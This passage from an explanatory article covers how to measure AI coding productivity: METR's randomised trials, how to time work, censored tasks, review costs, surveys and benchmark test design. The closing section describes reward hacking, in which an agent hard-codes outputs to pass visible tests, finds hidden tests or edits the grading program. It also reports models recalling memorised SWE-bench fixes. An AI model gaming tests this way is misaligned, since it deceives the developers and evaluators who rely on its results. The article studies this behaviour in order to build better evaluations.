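In this square, developers always work alone either first or straight after using the agent. If using the agent leaves them out of practice, only their performance when working alone will be worse. Adding three groups that go through the conditions in the opposite order fixes this, but the study then has to recruit enough people for six groups.

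### Set tasks and developers' own tasks

Crossover studies need tasks set by the researchers. The first well-known trial of an AI coding tool also used a set task, but it randomly assigned each developer to one condition. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript, 45 of them with GitHub Copilot and 50 without. They measured the time from when a participant received the starting files to the first submission that passed all 12 tests. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

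Peng and colleagues gave everyone the same task, so neither group had easier work. But they compared times only among people who finished, 35 in each group. Random assignment had balanced the groups at the start, but the finishers could still differ. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, the Copilot average includes slow people whose counterparts are missing from the control average, so the true gain may be larger.

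The choice of task has the opposite effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of what the model saw in training. Paying for speed also rewards developers who submit as soon as the tests pass, whatever the quality of the code. Other studies that set a task have milder forms of the same problem. One is Google's trial by Paradis and colleagues (2024), which found a 21% speed-up in a more realistic setting than a freelance job.

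Cui and colleagues (2025) ran three field experiments with developers doing their ordinary jobs and measured 26% more pull requests with AI. Becker and colleagues criticise this measure because a developer can split the same work into more pull requests. If AI makes it easy to fix the discount bug on the website and in the phone app as two pull requests instead of one, her measured output doubles but the shop gets the same fix.

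The figures also look further apart than they are because some measure time and others measure output. A developer who merges 26% more pull requests of the same size in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each (1 − 1/1.26).

| Trial | Work | Reported effect of AI | As time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | one set task, freelancers | 55.8% less time | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues | one set task, Google staff | 21% less time | −21% |
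| Cui and colleagues | ordinary work in companies | 26% more output | about −21%, if pull requests stayed the same size |
| Becker and colleagues | developers' own tasks, fixed in advance | 19% more time | +19% |

The models in the three earlier trials were older or weaker than those in the fourth, or were not named, so the fourth trial's result can't be attributed to worse AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

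For their trial at METR, Becker and colleagues wanted to study real work, using a unit that AI couldn't change. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed issues (bug reports, feature requests and similar work) that they wanted to do anyway, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for that issue. If it was, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If not, they could not use generative AI. Developers did the issues in any order and usually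 recorded their screens. They submitted each change for the project's normal review and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 issues between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Issues with AI allowed took 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the developers' forecasts showed that the AI group had, by chance, received slightly harder issues. METR's regression corrects for this. Pairing issues with similar forecasts and flipping a coin within each pair would have prevented most of the imbalance. According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, which reanalyses the data, the trial remains the best evidence of its kind and nobody is likely to repeat it.

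The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after months of using it they believed it had made them 20% faster. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long issues would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe because nobody does the same issue twice.

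Peng and colleagues' participants underestimated Copilot's effect, guessing a 35% gain when the measured reduction in completion time was 56%. The people without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average guess as the people who had just used it. That suggests such estimates mostly reflect what people expect of a tool, which is a reason to distrust them whether they are high or low.

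### Twenty-one explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues checked 21 things that might explain their result, using recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between subsets of issues.

| Their verdict | Candidate explanations |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | developers too optimistic about AI; developers very familiar with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
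| Unclear (10) | overuse of AI because of the experiment; untypical tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; the order in which developers did the issues; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poorer first pull requests; below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for the AI; poor use of what the models could do |
| Probably did not contribute (6) | unfamiliar code editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished issues; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

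Most of the other explanations depend on the first. Developers could always decline to use AI, so if they had known when it slowed them down, they would have stopped using it, and the overall result could hardly have been a slowdown. Some may have accepted slower work because it was easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, but that doesn't explain why they thought AI made them faster.

The evidence for the next four is consistent. Developers lost more time on kinds of work they had done often. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 75% of them said they read every line the AI wrote. One "wasted at least an hour" on an attempt that he then threw away. This evidence is statistically weak because dividing 246 issues into subsets leaves few in each. One developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to show that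 practice helps. After publication, another developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including him brings the group's estimated speedup to about zero.

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers chose the order of their issues after they knew which ones allowed AI, as the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) points out in *Are developers finally out of a job*. People get better at a new tool with use and tire as the day goes on, so the order can affect completion times. Tiredness by itself would only add noise, but it would bias the result if developers tended to do the no-AI issues first, while they were fresh, and left the AI ones for the evening. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out. To check whether learning affected the result, they removed up to the first eight AI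 issues of each developer, and the slowdown stayed about the same. A future trial could easily avoid the ordering problem by revealing the condition only when a developer starts an issue.

One participant maintains a web browser engine written in JavaScript, about a million lines long. He did 19 tasks on weekends over about a month, nine of them with AI allowed. A performance fix that he had expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours with AI, and a batch of tests that he had expected to take one hour took even longer. His estimates for work without AI were also off, some too high and some too low. For example, he allowed 20 minutes for a bug fix that took six. The agent kept breaking the project's conventions for tests despite examples in neighbouring folders, so he had to check its work repeatedly. He thought that getting an agent to do repetitive work was more fun than doing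 it himself, but not faster. He worked on one issue at a time, as the trial's set-up encouraged, and has since said he would now run all nine in parallel.

### "AI allowed" and "AI used"

METR randomised whether developers were allowed to use AI on each task, so its 19% estimate measures the effect of access to AI rather than use. To compare access with use, researchers watched a sample of the screen recordings and labelled the developer's activity about every ten seconds. Developers prompted no model in 16.4% of the 44 recordings where AI was allowed. Three of the 54 recordings where it was forbidden showed a developer using it, at least one of them apparently by accident.

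If permission matters only through use, researchers can estimate the effect of use by dividing:

effect of use = effect of permission / (share using AI when allowed − share using AI when forbidden)

For METR's trial, dividing the 19% slowdown by the difference in AI use between the two conditions (0.836 − 0.056) gives a slowdown of roughly 24% on the issues where permission changed what the developer did. The true correction is probably smaller, because the 16.4% of AI-allowed issues recorded as done without AI were classified without counting AI autocomplete, which most developers had on whenever it was allowed. Comparing the issues where people used AI with those where they didn't loses the benefit of randomisation, because developers skip AI on issues they can do from memory, which are quick anyway.

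Whether a study should measure the effect of having access to AI or of using it depends on the question. A company considering buying licences needs the effect of access, which includes people who ignore the tool, while a researcher testing whether an agent speeds up debugging needs the effect of use. Some studies therefore require participants to use AI, which makes the treatment clear but also forces them to use it on tasks where they would reasonably choose not to. Even under METR's looser rule, several participants said the experiment had led them to overuse AI.

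Researchers can check compliance with less effort than watching video takes. Peng and colleagues used Copilot's usage data and found that five of the 45 people in their Copilot group had never finished signing up. Such logs can show that someone had the tool and accepted its suggestions, but they can't show whether someone in the other group asked a chatbot on a phone. Search engines are the hardest case because they include AI summaries. METR allowed search engines in the no-AI condition, since a ban would have made the work unlike normal development.

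### The follow-up, and the developers who would not go without

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned readers not to rely on them. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear gain.

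Becker and colleagues had suspected that AI would help more on small, new projects. The new recruits' projects included more of these, yet the estimated benefit was smaller for them than for the other group. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance, but the groups may also have differed in which tasks they kept out of the trial.

Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", adding that they would take him 20 hours by hand. To see the effect, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves six minutes on each of six tasks and 96 minutes on each of the other four. With AI, all ten would take 13 hours instead of 20, a reduction of 35%.

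Suppose a developer must submit each of her ten tasks before a coin flip decides whether she can use AI on it. Working without AI would add more than an hour and a half to each of the four largest, so she does those with AI outside the trial and submits the other six. METR randomizes and measures the six correctly and finds that AI reduces completion time by 5%. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise, but it would still leave out tasks like the four she withheld.

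The same selection problem occurs at two other points. Developers who are most attached to AI decline to join, and METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept doing some tasks without AI. Others join but don't finish the tasks they are randomly assigned to do without AI. One developer completed none of those tasks, so the data lacked the long completion times that would have made AI look good.

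METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real gains. The argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial, developers badly misjudged the average benefit, and the trial didn't test whether they could rank their tasks by benefit. Still, a developer who expects to save 18 hours on a task is likely to save some time, and including the missing tasks seems much more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, though by an unknown amount.

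Timing was also a problem because people who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. Some developers had also begun to choose different tasks because they had agents. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes between the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, which can differ a lot. For example, a developer might need a full week to fix five bugs by hand. With an agent, she fixes them in four days and spends the fifth building a sales dashboard that would have taken her two weeks by hand. She is 1.25 times as fast on her old tasks and three times as fast on the work she now does, which would have taken three weeks by hand. If nobody ever uses the dashboard, her week's work is no more valuable than before.

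### Six ways to redesign the trial

METR proposed six alternatives, none of which solves every problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay could reduce refusals, because a developer who won't give up AI for months may do so for a week at $150 an hour. These experiments would work best if they included every task on the developer's to-do list for that week, so that developers couldn't withhold any. But a job that takes an agent two hours and a developer 20 hours without AI would fill half the week when assigned to the no-AI condition, so researchers would learn about very few such jobs.

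Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study would stop developers from selecting tasks according to the coin flip. But METR points out that this design worsens selection in who agrees to take part. Someone who won't do half their work without AI is unlikely to accept a 50% chance of doing all of it without AI. The design also needs many more developers, as follows from the effective-sample formula.

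Fixed tasks remove the choice of task. METR has since taken this approach furthest in its pilot of 30 November 2026, its latest result on the question. The pilot randomised people between two models, so nobody had to go without AI. The comparison group in Peng and colleagues' trial also gave up nothing it was used to, but only by accident, because the trial finished in June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. Studies can now vary access to a newer model, as that trial varied access to any AI.

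The pilot has no human-only condition, and even a long chain of its model-to-model comparisons would have to start with a trial without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes replacing that trial with estimates of how long the tasks would take a person. Its example is a basic interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which would have taken a person about 80 hours in 2022. Engineers with the latest AI would then do 50 such tasks, averaging an hour each, for roughly $10,000 per model. The price is attractive, but any error in the estimated hours would carry over to every speed-up, and the design is not randomised. Each new model also needs different engineers on each task, since people remember how they solved it.

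METR has also proposed testing agents alone, which requires no volunteers. This measures the model-only condition, so it can't show whether developers are faster with AI than without it.

Observational data also avoid refusals, because people work as they like. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish-language index of its research notes, lists a study in which Amy Deng used 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the gains. Such records can offer little more than an upper limit, because they include work, like the sales dashboard, that nobody would have done by hand.

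The remaining method is the questionnaire. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold increase for March 2025, reported a twofold increase for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold a year later. Their answers were consistent with one another, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies. But the 2025 trial showed that consistent answers can be inaccurate, and METR's own staff, who knew that history, gave the lowest figures of any group. The 1.3-fold estimate covers the same period in which developers in METR's trial took 19% longer with AI. The two results could both be right, because the survey measured value rather than speed and the trial's developers were specialists in old, large projects, but the survey can't show that they are.

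## Measuring time, effort and cost

Two studies of speed can time different things. Suppose the developer at the shop hands the discount bug to an agent. She starts writing instructions at 9:00 and finishes 10 minutes later. The agent then runs for 40 minutes while she does other work. At 9:50 she starts checking its fix, and 15 minutes later she opens a pull request. A colleague starts reading it at 9:00 the next morning and merges it at 9:10.

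| Quantity | For this fix | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from start to finish | 24 hours 10 minutes | How soon does the customer get the fix? |
| Active time, when people work on the task | 35 minutes (25 hers, 10 her colleague's) | How much labour does a fix take? |
| Waiting time, when nobody does | 40 minutes for the agent, almost 23 hours for the colleague | What is holding the fix up? |
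| Review time, the part of active time spent checking | 25 minutes | How much labour would remain if the agent never made a mistake? |
| Machine cost | 40 minutes of agent time and a bill for tokens | What does the company pay on top of salaries? |

When developers use AI, time, effort and cost don't always improve together. In the comparison of Copilot with OpenHands, participants using OpenHands, the agent, spent half as much of their own time per correct solution, but the solutions arrived no sooner.

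Machine cost used to be small enough to ignore. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. For October, OpenAI put the median at $2,400. That would buy 16 hours of a developer's time at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial, so a trial that counted only human minutes would miss most of the cost. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models, however. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends reporting minutes and money in separate columns because the dollar value of a minute differs between companies.

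### Four ways to record time

The easiest method is to ask developers how long their work took. Becker and colleagues had developers report their minutes on each issue and checked the reports against the length of the screen recordings. On the same issues, the slowdown with AI was 24% according to the reports and 25% according to the recordings. The same developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, so developers can report their minutes accurately and still be wrong about how much time a tool saves them.

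Self-reports also depend on which activities count as work. In a survey described in *Knowledge Activation* (2026), users of a plugin for an AI assistant said that it saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, or 6.5% of a 40-hour week. Surveys with detailed lists of activities find that developers spend only 11–16% of the week writing code, which would make 2.6 hours between 40% and 60% of their coding time. If coding includes debugging and similar work, it takes up more than 60% of the week, and the same saving is about a tenth of coding time.

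Code-hosting platforms record when each pull request is opened and merged. These timestamps cover everyone and don't rely on memory, but they don't measure time spent working. A pull request opened at 6 p.m. on Friday and merged at 9 a.m. on Monday appears to have taken 63 hours. In companies, waiting for review can make up most of the interval. The timestamps also miss any work done before the first commit, including the time a developer spent explaining the task to an agent.

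Screen recordings show what people did, but labelling them takes a lot of work. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video by hand, then discarded recordings that were badly broken, that showed forbidden AI use, or whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. That left 84 hours. With AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sorts recordings of developers using Copilot into fourteen states that don't overlap, such as writing a prompt, viewing source code or being idle. Two researchers coded a fifth of the video separately and reached an agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When a recording shows a developer looking at code, a viewer can't tell whether she is checking the AI's work, learning how the program fits together or thinking about something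 unrelated.

Editor logs automatically record keystrokes, opened files and prompts, but they miss work outside the editor, such as reloading a page in a browser or working out a calculation on paper. Researchers must also decide how many minutes without a keystroke to count as work. A five-minute limit leaves out some of the hardest thinking, while a one-hour limit includes lunch breaks.

For coding agents, the equivalent log is the session transcript. METR (2026) estimated its staff's active time with Claude Code by counting every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message. This method counts ten minutes for a developer who types "continue" and goes back to her email, and also for one who types a message and spends the next half hour reading the result in another program.

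### Several agents at once

The developer worked on another task during the 40 minutes the agent spent on the discount bug. If she reports elapsed time for both tasks, she counts those minutes twice. Reporting only active time avoids this if she can remember when she switched between tasks, but some developers in METR's second trial said they couldn't.

The gap between agent time and human time grows as each person runs more agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of people using OpenAI's Codex manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, so timing the agents instead of the people would have recorded about three times as much work time.

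METR's transcript analysis counts each ten-minute window once per person, however many sessions are open, and splits that time equally among the sessions in which the person typed something. This is reasonable on average but can give strange results for a single task. In one session, a staff member sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. A language model estimated that the work would have taken a person 785 minutes, and METR calculated that AI had made it 196 times as fast, which implies that the task took about four minutes of human time.

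Across the seven staff members, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest speed-up also ran the most agents, averaging 2.32 at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR treats these speed-up figures as soft upper bounds. The model's estimates of how long the work would take by hand were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own estimates, and were usually higher. METR had only 34 human estimates for this comparison.

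Interruptions cause a subtler error. At 9:50 the developer breaks off her other task to check the agent's fix for the discount bug. If she later needs five minutes to find her place again, those minutes are recorded under the other task, even though the bug caused the delay. Making everyone do one task at a time, as METR's first trial encouraged, avoids both problems, but it excludes a way of working that may account for much of the gain.

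A better solution is to time the whole batch. Researchers can give a developer ten bugs, let her work on them in any order and with as many agents as she likes, and record her total hours until all ten are done. This avoids double counting and includes the time she spends switching between bugs. But ten bugs now yield only one measurement, so the study needs many more developers or many more weeks.

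### Unfinished tasks

Some participants run out of time or give up. In a hypothetical study, 20 developers try the same task with a 60-minute limit. Four of the ten developers without AI finish, after 30, 40, 45 and 53 minutes. Eight of the ten with AI finish, after 25, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 52 and 55 minutes.

Excluding unfinished attempts, the average time is 42 minutes without AI and 44 minutes with it. AI seems to slow people down, even though twice as many developers finished with it, because the AI average includes slower developers who finished with its help and the other average leaves such developers out. Peng and colleagues also compared only developers who finished, so their result could be biased in the same way.

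CentaurEval scored each unfinished attempt as 60 minutes, the time limit, so that every developer counts toward the average. This gives averages of 52.8 minutes without AI and 47.2 with it, a saving of 5.6 minutes. But the saving depends on the time limit. If the researchers had allowed two hours and no one else had finished, the averages would be 88.8 and 59.2, a saving of 29.6 minutes. The score also mixes speed with success. A group in which everyone finishes after 50 minutes gets the same average as one in which half finish after 40 minutes and half never finish.

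Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses what the researchers actually know about an unfinished attempt: that it took longer than the time they observed. Statisticians call such an attempt censored. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of people who are still working at each moment. Every time someone finishes, it multiplies the current share by

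1 − (number finishing now / number still working just before)

If ten developers start a task and one finishes after 30 minutes, the estimated share who haven't finished is 9/10. At 35 minutes another leaves for a meeting, which doesn't change the share but reduces the number being observed to eight. When one of those eight finishes at 40 minutes, the share becomes 9/10 × 7/8, or about 79%. The calculation includes the developer who left only up to the time she left.

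In the example with 20 developers, the share of the AI group still working falls below half after 50 minutes, so the median time is 50 minutes. Without AI, the share never falls below half, so the median can only be reported as more than 60 minutes. To compare the whole curves, researchers often estimate a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 in favour of AI means that, among people still working, those with AI finish at twice the rate of those without it.

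Survival analysis assumes that people who stop early would have gone on to finish at the same rate as those who stayed. That is reasonable for a developer who leaves for a meeting, but not for one who quits because she is stuck or because she was randomly assigned to work without AI. The assumption fails even more clearly for an agent that submits a wrong fix after 12 minutes, because nobody cut it off, and treating the attempt as censored would imply that it was on its way to succeeding. For agents, and for people who submit wrong answers, researchers should instead report the share who have submitted a correct solution by each point in time, and count a wrong submission as a failure from then on.

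In METR's first trial, missing data changed the estimated slowdown only slightly. Developers failed to complete 13 issues they had committed to, 7 without AI and 6 with it, and dropped another 24, mostly because the issue was too hard or no longer relevant. Among developers who completed everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall 19%. For 27 issues that nobody had reviewed by the end, Becker and colleagues filled in the average post-review time for the condition. They then tried extreme values, an hour for one condition and zero for the other, and the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

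### When trying the model first saves time

Developers with an agent can try it on a task and do the task by hand only if they reject the result. The expected human time is

r + (1 − p)h + e·d

where r is the time to review the result, p the chance that the developer accepts it, h the time to do the task by hand, e the chance that she accepts a result with a defect, and d the time to repair that defect later. She always spends r. She spends h only when she rejects the result, and d only when a defect gets past her.

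Take p = 0.46, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and h = 3 hours, and assume that a review takes half an hour and that no defects get through. The expected time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours

which saves 0.88 hours, or 29%, even though the attempt fails more often than not. Without defects, trying the model first pays whenever p exceeds r/h, here one in six. With defects, p has to exceed (r + e·d)/h. If 5% of tasks ended with an accepted defect that took ten hours to repair, the expected time would rise to 2.62 hours and more than half of the saving would be gone. People write defects too, so a fair comparison uses only the extra ones that come with the model.

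The formula comes from *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, few of them in software. The formula counts the model's running time but not defects. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt, so trying the model first saves time only if it succeeds more than 27% of the time. GPT-4o's work beat the expert's 12.5% of the time, and trying it first made experts slower. For o4-mini the rate was 29.1%, and experts were 1.02 times as fast as without the model. GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times as fast as experts, but after review and repeated work, experts were only 1.12 times as fast as without it.

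Several of the assumptions are rough. *GDPval* counts a draft as acceptable only if it beats the expert's, and assumes the expert redoes rejected drafts from scratch. Lijo shows that if repairs took no time, GPT-5's gain would be 3.56 times, so the true figure lies between *GDPval*'s estimate and 3.56. It can't be higher, because reviewing every draft takes 27% of the original time however good the model is. The estimate also omits the time spent writing instructions and steering the model. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

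The biggest difficulty is that r and e depend on each other, since a developer can always cut her review time by reading less. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. The best amount of checking is then

V = κ × ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R)

where q is the chance that the draft has a defect, c the cost of missing it and R the cost of repairing it on the spot. If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. A developer whose agent makes mistakes in 10% of drafts should check each for about 12 minutes, and one whose agent makes them in 1% for less than a minute.

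Suppose the first developer wrongly believes that her agent's error rate is 1%. She skips most of the checking and saves about 12 minutes per task, but once the extra defects have been repaired, she has lost 33.5 minutes. A trial that stops timing when she submits would record her as the faster developer. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers checking drafts of financial briefs. When they were told that 3% of drafts contained an error but 30% did, 29 of 40 reviewers checked nothing, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. No wrong figures got through when reviewers knew the true rate. The result fits the model, but it is weak evidence about how tired developers behave, because the reviewers were language models following the costs written in their prompt.

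The formula gives an average in hours, while METR's 19% comes from a regression that estimates the typical proportional change per issue. If AI turns a 10-minute job into 15 minutes and a 10-hour job into 8, the typical change is a slowdown of about 10%, but total hours fall by 19%. Lijo reanalysed METR's data for total hours and found a slowdown of 24%. The change in total hours matters more to a company that pays by the hour.

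### Quality minus cost

A single score for quality and effort would make sessions easier to rank. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, propose

score = z(quality) − z(cost)

where z converts a value into the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the same task. A session with quality one standard deviation above average and cost half a standard deviation below it scores 1.5. Cost is the number of tokens the user writes plus half the tokens the AI writes, on the reasoning that reading takes less effort than writing.

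Among travel-planning sessions in the top quality band, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70-fold difference. Measuring success alone would miss this difference. But the range depends only on the two most extreme sessions, so it is a poor guide to how much typical sessions differ.

Three of the four tasks were travel planning, summarising related research and analysing tables. In the fourth, which was the closest to software development, 42 people had to test a hypothesis in Python and submit a chart. Costlier sessions tended to produce worse work on this task (a correlation of −0.48) but better work on the research summaries (+0.55). In a coding trial, a long conversation could similarly mean that a developer is refining a design or is stuck.

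The score would need changes to work for coding agents. An agent may write thousands of tokens that nobody reads while it runs tests, and the formula would count half of them as the developer's effort. Active minutes would be a better measure. Because the score is relative to the other sessions in the study, it also can't show whether a developer would have done better without AI. A one-standard-deviation gain in quality offsets a one-standard-deviation increase in effort only because Imai and colleagues weighted the two equally, though their main findings held up when they varied the weights.

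Users' ratings were a poor substitute for measuring cost. When results were equally good, people in costlier sessions were less satisfied, but in the Python task they were more confident in them.

### Asking people how much they gain

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. About a quarter were software engineers, and more than a third were academics or PhD students. The median respondent thought that AI made tasks three times as fast. Three questions about the value of the work had lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected this gap because people with AI take on less valuable work, such as building a sales dashboard.

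METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Answers to two of the value questions differed noticeably when they should have matched. Someone who would need twice as long without AI to deliver the same value should also say that they would deliver half the value in the same time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. Finally, METR's own staff gave low answers, although their work may differ from other people's.

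The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. That seems consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries.

METR also looked at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what agents could do didn't match its own experience, and it had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

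## Measuring correctness with automated tests and human review

Studies of speed also need to check whether each task was done correctly, since saving time means little if the code is wrong. Most use automated tests, which run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. For the shop's discount bug, a test could put a $100 item in the basket, apply a 10% discount, reload the checkout page and check that the price is still $90.

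### How tests score a solution

Developers and agents can run visible tests while they work. Researchers run hidden tests after submission, because a solution can pass the visible tests and still fail on other inputs.

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding agents, uses only hidden tests to check solutions. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of an issue that the project has since resolved and the code from before the fix. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others are regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so they catch damage to features that already worked. A solution counts only if it passes every test.

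All-or-nothing scoring gives a solution with one small error the same score as no solution. Researchers can give partial credit by reporting the share of tests passed, but that share depends on which tests exist. If a shop's code has 19 regression tests and one test for a discount bug, a developer who submits the old code unchanged scores 95%. Partial credit makes more sense if it counts only the tests that fail on the old code.

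Flaky tests pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. A test might wait one second for a page that occasionally takes two. If a solution must pass all of 200 tests, and each fails by chance once in a thousand runs, a perfect solution fails about 18% of the time. Researchers can run the tests many times on a known correct solution and drop those whose results vary. In the original SWE-bench, some tests also passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 484 of the 500 problems in the Verified version as usable on the group's own machines.

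### Checking the tests

Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is the usual measure of how thorough the tests are, but it can be misleading. For example, a test that checks only that a shop's checkout page loads will also run the discount calculation. Those lines count as covered, but the test would pass even if the price were wrong.

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect a mistake in the code. A program makes many copies of the code, puts one small fault in each, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies on which at least one test fails. If the tests fail on 35 of 50 copies, the score is 70%. Some of the other 15 may behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect the change. If five do, they are excluded, and the score is 35 out of 45, or 78%.

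Participants' own tests can be graded in a similar way. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail. This amounts to mutation testing with the real bug as the only fault. The tests should also pass on a correct fix, since a test that always fails would also fail on the broken code.

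### Who should write the tests

Participants shouldn't write the tests used to grade their code, because they would repeat their mistakes in the tests. For example, a developer who forgets that customers can pay with gift cards will write neither the code nor the test for them. Someone else should write the tests before seeing any of the solutions.

Benchmarks often reuse the tests that a project's developers wrote for their own solution, and other correct solutions can fail them. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One problem was to make a tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind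 of data a variable holds. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. For example, one original change had fixed three issues, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated the error rate at 5–10%. Even at the lower figure, tests like these would distort a comparison of the three conditions, because they favour whoever comes closest to the original solution. A model that saw the original fix in training may reproduce a function name that a developer couldn't guess from the description.

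Tests that open the page and read the price, as a customer would, work with any design. When the tests rely on a particular name, the instructions should give it. Lu and colleagues also have each task's author check the grading by writing a wrong solution designed to pass and a valid one that differs from the author's own. For open-ended tasks, they use a language model to adjust the tests to the names used in each solution. This accepts more correct solutions, but the model's errors can affect the grading.

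### Why wrong solutions pass

The other reason OpenAI gave for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test problems during training. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know what caused the remaining failures. It found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` option that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the version of the software in which the option had appeared.

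OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them. The test shows that the models had memorized some solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of this, over SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed".

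An agent can also pass tests by cheating. If a visible test uses a $100 basket, the agent could make the checkout return $90 for any $100 basket and leave the bug in place. Researchers call this reward hacking. Hidden tests with other baskets would catch this, but an agent that finds the hidden tests or edits the grading program can cheat on those too.

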